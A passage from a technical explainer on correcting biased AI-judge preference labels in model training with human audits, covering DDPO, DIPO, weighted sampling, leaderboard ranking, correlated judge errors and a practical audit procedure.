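$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for the prompt}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ controls how close $\pi$ stays to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A response has a high reward if training has made it more probable. DPO minimises the usual log-loss on the reward gap $u$ between the two responses in each pair.

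Write $\ell(u,1)$ for the loss when the label favours the first response and $\ell(u,0)$ when it favours the second. Debiased DPO (DDPO) minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{judge's pairs}} \ell(u_j, f_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{audited}} w_i\,\big[\ell(u_i,f_i) - \ell(u_i,h_i)\big],$$

where $f$ and $h$ are now the judge's and the rater's labels, and $w_i$ is a weight explained below. This is PPI applied to the loss of every candidate model at once. An audited pair on which judge and rater agree contributes nothing. Because $\ell(u,0)-\ell(u,1)=u$, each disagreement pushes the reward gap towards the rater's choice with constant force. With enough audited pairs of both kinds, the corrected loss in the example is lowest at a gap of 0 for advice and for facts.

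If the audit includes too few pairs of some kind, the corrected loss can have no minimum. Suppose only five audited pairs are of a rare kind. In four of them the judge picked the longer response and the rater picked the shorter, and they agreed on the fifth. The audit then estimates that the judge overstates the share of pairs in which the longer response wins by 80 percentage points. If the judge picks the longer response in 70% of the unaudited pairs of that kind, subtracting 80 points gives a corrected share of −10%. Because that share is negative, the loss keeps falling as the reward for length falls.

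The weights matter when the human labels come from an older dataset, whose responses another model wrote. Each audited pair gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Hum}}(y_1 \mid x)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{AI}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Hum}}(y_2 \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{AI}}$ is the model that wrote the judge's pairs and $\pi_{\text{Hum}}$ the one that wrote the human-labelled pairs. Responses that the newer model writes more often therefore count for more. These ratios become extreme for long texts. If every token in two 200-token responses is just 1% more probable under the newer model, the pair's weight is about 54, and a few such pairs can dominate the correction. The formula has no factor for the prompts, so both datasets need the same mix of prompts.

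Xia and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward the trained model loses compared with the best possible one. They assume realizability, meaning that some language model of the chosen type represents the raters' rewards exactly, which also requires raters to follow the Bradley-Terry model. They assume overlap, meaning that the weights and the starting model's probabilities all stay above some positive number $\epsilon$. If $v$ measures the complexity of the language model and $\nu$ is the rate at which judge and rater disagree on any given pair, the loss in reward is at most of the order of

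$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac{v}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{v\,\nu}{n}} + \sqrt{\nu}\,\|\hat w - w\|\right).$$

The last term is the error in estimating the weights, and it disappears if the developer knows them. A good judge reduces the number of human labels needed to keep the middle term small. When $\nu$ falls from 0.4 to 0.1, a quarter as many labels keep that term the same size.

But $\nu$ can't be small where people disagree. If raters split 70–30, even a judge that always picks the majority's choice disagrees with 30% of them. And a language model can give a particular 100-token response a probability below $10^{-30}$, which makes $1/\epsilon$ very large. The bound shows how the error shrinks with more data, but not how large it is. A developer also can't use the bound to decide whether to include the judge at all, since the unrelated judge in the length example made the estimate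 worse.

Xia and colleagues' other method doesn't need the Bradley-Terry model. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) maximises the probability that raters prefer the trained model's response to the starting model's, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The debiased version, DIPO, uses the judge to estimate this win rate on new responses, then subtracts the judge's weighted error on the audited pairs. The remaining bias depends on the product of two errors, one in the judge's preference probabilities and one in the estimated probabilities of the audited responses, so the product is zero if either set of probabilities is exactly right.

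DIPO can also reach the lowest variance possible for a well-behaved estimator, but the proof assumes that the judge's probabilities approach the raters' as the data grow. An off-the-shelf judge with a fixed bias toward length does not meet this assumption.

### What the experiments tested

In their main experiments, Xia and colleagues started from fully labelled datasets, flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate a judge, and restored the true label on 20% of the pairs. They also ran a test with Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, as the judge. The table gives the trained models' win rates. Where there were two sampling settings, it uses the results from the more random one. The film-review model's win rates are against its starting model, and the other models' are against responses from the datasets.

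| Task | Source of the "true" labels | Uncorrected DPO | DDPO | DPO with all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | GPT-4o mini | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Reddit summaries | People | 45.5% | 63.9% | 62.1% |
| Dialogue | People | 59.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| Dialogue, weak model as judge | Qwen3-30B | 74.5% | 79.8% | 84.5% |

Correction helped in every row. It closed at least three quarters of the gap to training on all the true labels when labels were flipped at random, and about half when the weak model was the judge.

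Random flips are an easy kind of error to correct. If a share $p$ of raters prefers a response, flipping 40% of the labels changes the share to

$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p.$$

The flips weaken every preference (90% becomes 58%) but never reverse a majority or turn a tie into a preference, so these experiments don't test the patterned errors that create preferences. The weak-judge test is closer to practice, since a small model's mistakes probably follow patterns. The small model agreed with the larger one on 62.4% of pairs.

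DDPO's results also omit an obvious comparison with a model trained only on the 20% of pairs that have true labels. When the true labels for a kind of pair are evenly split, the unweighted correction estimates the choice rate with a standard error 36% larger than using the true labels alone. With the best PPI++ weight, adding the flipped labels would improve the estimate about as much as collecting 3% more human labels. Much of DDPO's advantage over uncorrected training may therefore come from giving the true labels more influence, and the judge's labels may have added little.

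People supplied the true labels for only two of the four rows, and GPT-4o mini graded the final responses in those two. In the weak-judge test, Qwen3-30B both supplied the "human" labels and graded the results, so the win rates measure how well correction recovers one language model's preferences from another's.

The results for DIPO are less consistent. In a test that used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in place of people and Qwen3-30B as the judge, DIPO raised the win rate for summaries only from 65.5% to 67.8%. Training on all of gpt-oss-20b's labels gave 82.7%, and another version of IPO, which trains on a fixed dataset and makes no correction, reached 74.6%.

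### When people judge some pairs more often than others

A developer may want more human labels on political questions than on recipes. Carlson and Dell's framework, MAR-S (Missing At Random Structured Data), allows this if every pair has a known, non-zero chance of selection. For a simple average, the corrected estimate is the mean over all pairs of

$$f_i + \frac{A_i}{\pi_i}(h_i - f_i),$$

where $\pi_i$ is now the chance that pair $i$ enters the audit, and $A_i$ is 1 if it does and 0 if not.

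Suppose 9,000 pairs concern everyday matters and 1,000 concern politics. The judge's choice rate is 10 points too high on the everyday pairs and 40 points too high on the political ones, so its average error is 13 points. The developer audits 5% of the everyday pairs and 55% of the political ones, 1,000 in all. The plain average error in the audit is 26.5 points, about twice the right correction. Weighting each pair by the inverse of its selection rate, which is 20 for everyday pairs and about 1.8 for political ones, brings the average back to 13.

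Carlson and Dell show that the most efficient rate for sampling human judgments is proportional to the square root of the judge's mean squared error. If the judge contradicts raters four times as often on one kind of pair as on another, that kind should therefore be sampled at twice the rate. Nobody knows these error rates in advance, so Carlson and Dell suggest using rough guides such as the model's stated confidence.

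Some common practices leave part of the data with no chance of selection. Carlson and Dell give the examples of checking only documents that contain certain keywords, or only documents from one period, and then applying the correction to everything. They also warn against letting annotators skip texts they find hard to assess, which makes selection depend on the text in ways that the recorded probabilities don't capture.

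Many systems choose the next pair to compare based on earlier answers. SURF, for example, sends raters the clips on which its reward models disagree. Sargent and colleagues study how this affects leaderboards that rank language models. If a platform mostly compares the current leaders, those comparisons dominate an unweighted fit, and the ranking can be wrong no matter how much data the platform collects. Their method, PP-Rank, divides each human label by the probability that the platform would choose that pair of models at that moment, and it can give the judge a separate weight for each pair.

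One test compared nominal 90% intervals from PPI++ and PP-Rank for all 45 differences in score between ten language models. When the platform's sampling favoured the five leading models, the least reliable PPI++ interval never contained the true value, while the least reliable PP-Rank interval contained it 88% of the time. The PPI++ figure rose to 86% when the platform sampled pairs almost evenly. PP-Rank also reduced the mean squared error by 30% to 36% compared with human labels alone. A Skywork reward model made the "human" choices, so the test examines the sampling problem, not how well judges predict people.

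Sargent and colleagues also prove that if raters' choices vary and the probability of asking them about some pair of models falls to zero over time, that pair's win rate can't be estimated at the usual speed, where four times the data halves the error.

### Correcting without human labels

In *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, Egami and Shin (2026) propose a correction that uses no trusted labels. It needs at least three imperfect measures, such as the answers of three different language models, and their errors must be independent given the true answer and the observed features of the text.

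Three yes-or-no judges can produce eight patterns of answers, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the true share of "yes" answers, and for each judge the rates of "yes" when the truth is "yes" and when it is "no". Under independence, the frequencies therefore determine each judge's error rates. The judge in the length example that follows the rater has rates of 100% and 40%, so the corrected share is

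$$\frac{0.70 - 0.40}{1.00 - 0.40} = 0.50.$$

With three judges the numbers match exactly and nothing is left over to test the assumption. A fourth judge leaves six conditions to check.

The method's weak point is its assumption that judges make errors independently. If three judges all favour length in the same pairs, they agree perfectly, and the resulting estimates are that the judges make no errors and that 70% of raters prefer the longer response.

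Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models have more correlated errors. On one benchmark, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Carlson and Dell also found correlated errors when models classified newspaper articles in two tasks, and the correlation was strongest among commercial frontier models.

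*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Some of that correlation must come from events that no forecaster could have predicted. If three judges' errors were equally variable and this strongly correlated, averaging their judgments would reduce the typical random error by only 8%, compared with 42% if their errors were independent.

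Preferences raise a further difficulty because there may be no single true answer. When raters split 60–40, three good judges may all pick the majority's choice, and all three are then wrong about the same 40% of raters. Conditioning on the text doesn't remove these shared errors, because the judges' answers to a given text carry no information about which rater happened to respond.

Egami and Shin also tested the method on a question with a more definite answer, whether online complaints in China accused prefecture-level officials of wrongdoing. Intervals based on a single language model contained the expert-based estimate in 15% to 57% of resamples. Intervals from their method contained it in 86%, and those from a correction using 500 expert labels contained it in 98%. They recommend collecting trusted labels whenever independence is in serious doubt.

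*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) allows models' errors to depend on one another in any way. A panel of models then gives only a range for the true share, and narrowing it requires outside evidence about the models' accuracy. Suppose earlier audits show that a judge picks the longer response in 95% to 100% of pairs where raters prefer it, and in 30% to 50% of the others. If the judge now picks the longer response 70% of the time, the raters' share lies between 40% and 62%. That range includes an even split, so the developer has no grounds for rewarding length.

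### What correction cannot supply

A sample of human judgments can only correct synthetic labels for the kinds of pair that raters saw. Giving human labels more weight doesn't help with a format that no rater has judged, because that format has no human labels to weight. Training alone can create this problem, since a language model that learns from the corrected reward starts to write responses unlike those the raters judged.

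Correction also doesn't determine whose preferences a model should learn. Suppose crowdworkers choose longer responses 50% of the time, a product's paying users 65%, and the judge 70%. Correcting the judge's labels with an audit by crowdworkers would move the estimate from 70% to 50%. If the developer meant to serve the paying users, this would increase the error from 5 percentage points to 15.

The method also treats each human label as correct. If 60% of raters who can't choose between two letters of condolence click the first one shown, a perfect correction reproduces the 60%. Randomizing the order would produce an even split, but would not reveal that the raters had no preference.

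### An audit, step by step

Take a developer with 100,000 synthetic labels and money for 2,000 human judgments.

1. Name the population and recruit raters from it. Before looking at any labels, list the features that might mislead the judge, such as length, formatting, refusals and political stance.

2. Sort the pairs into about ten kinds by topic and by these features. Draw at least 100 pairs at random from each kind, and spend the remaining 1,000 judgments on kinds where the stakes are high or several judges disagree. Record every pair's chance of selection. A hundred judgments measure a choice rate to within about 10 points, and 400 to within about 5.

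3. Hide the judge's label, show the responses in random order, and let raters answer "equally good" or "can't choose". Count the refusals for each kind of pair, since they may be concentrated among people with one view.

4. Split the audited pairs at random into a half for correction and a half for testing. Don't use the testing half to adjust the judge's prompt or the weight $\lambda$.

5. Compare the judge's choice rate with the raters' for each kind of pair and each listed feature. With 20 comparisons at the 95% level, about one will look like a bias by chance, so collect new judgments on any surprising result.

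6. Train one reward model on the human labels alone, one on the pooled labels and one with the corrected loss. Compare their log-loss on the testing half, weighting each pair by the inverse of its chance of selection, and look at each kind separately. If the corrected model doesn't beat the one trained on human labels alone, the synthetic labels are not worth using.

7. Train the language model, collect its new responses and send a random sample of pairs to raters. If the reward model now predicts their choices much worse than it did in the testing half, the language model has moved beyond what the audit covered, and those pairs need human labels before training continues.
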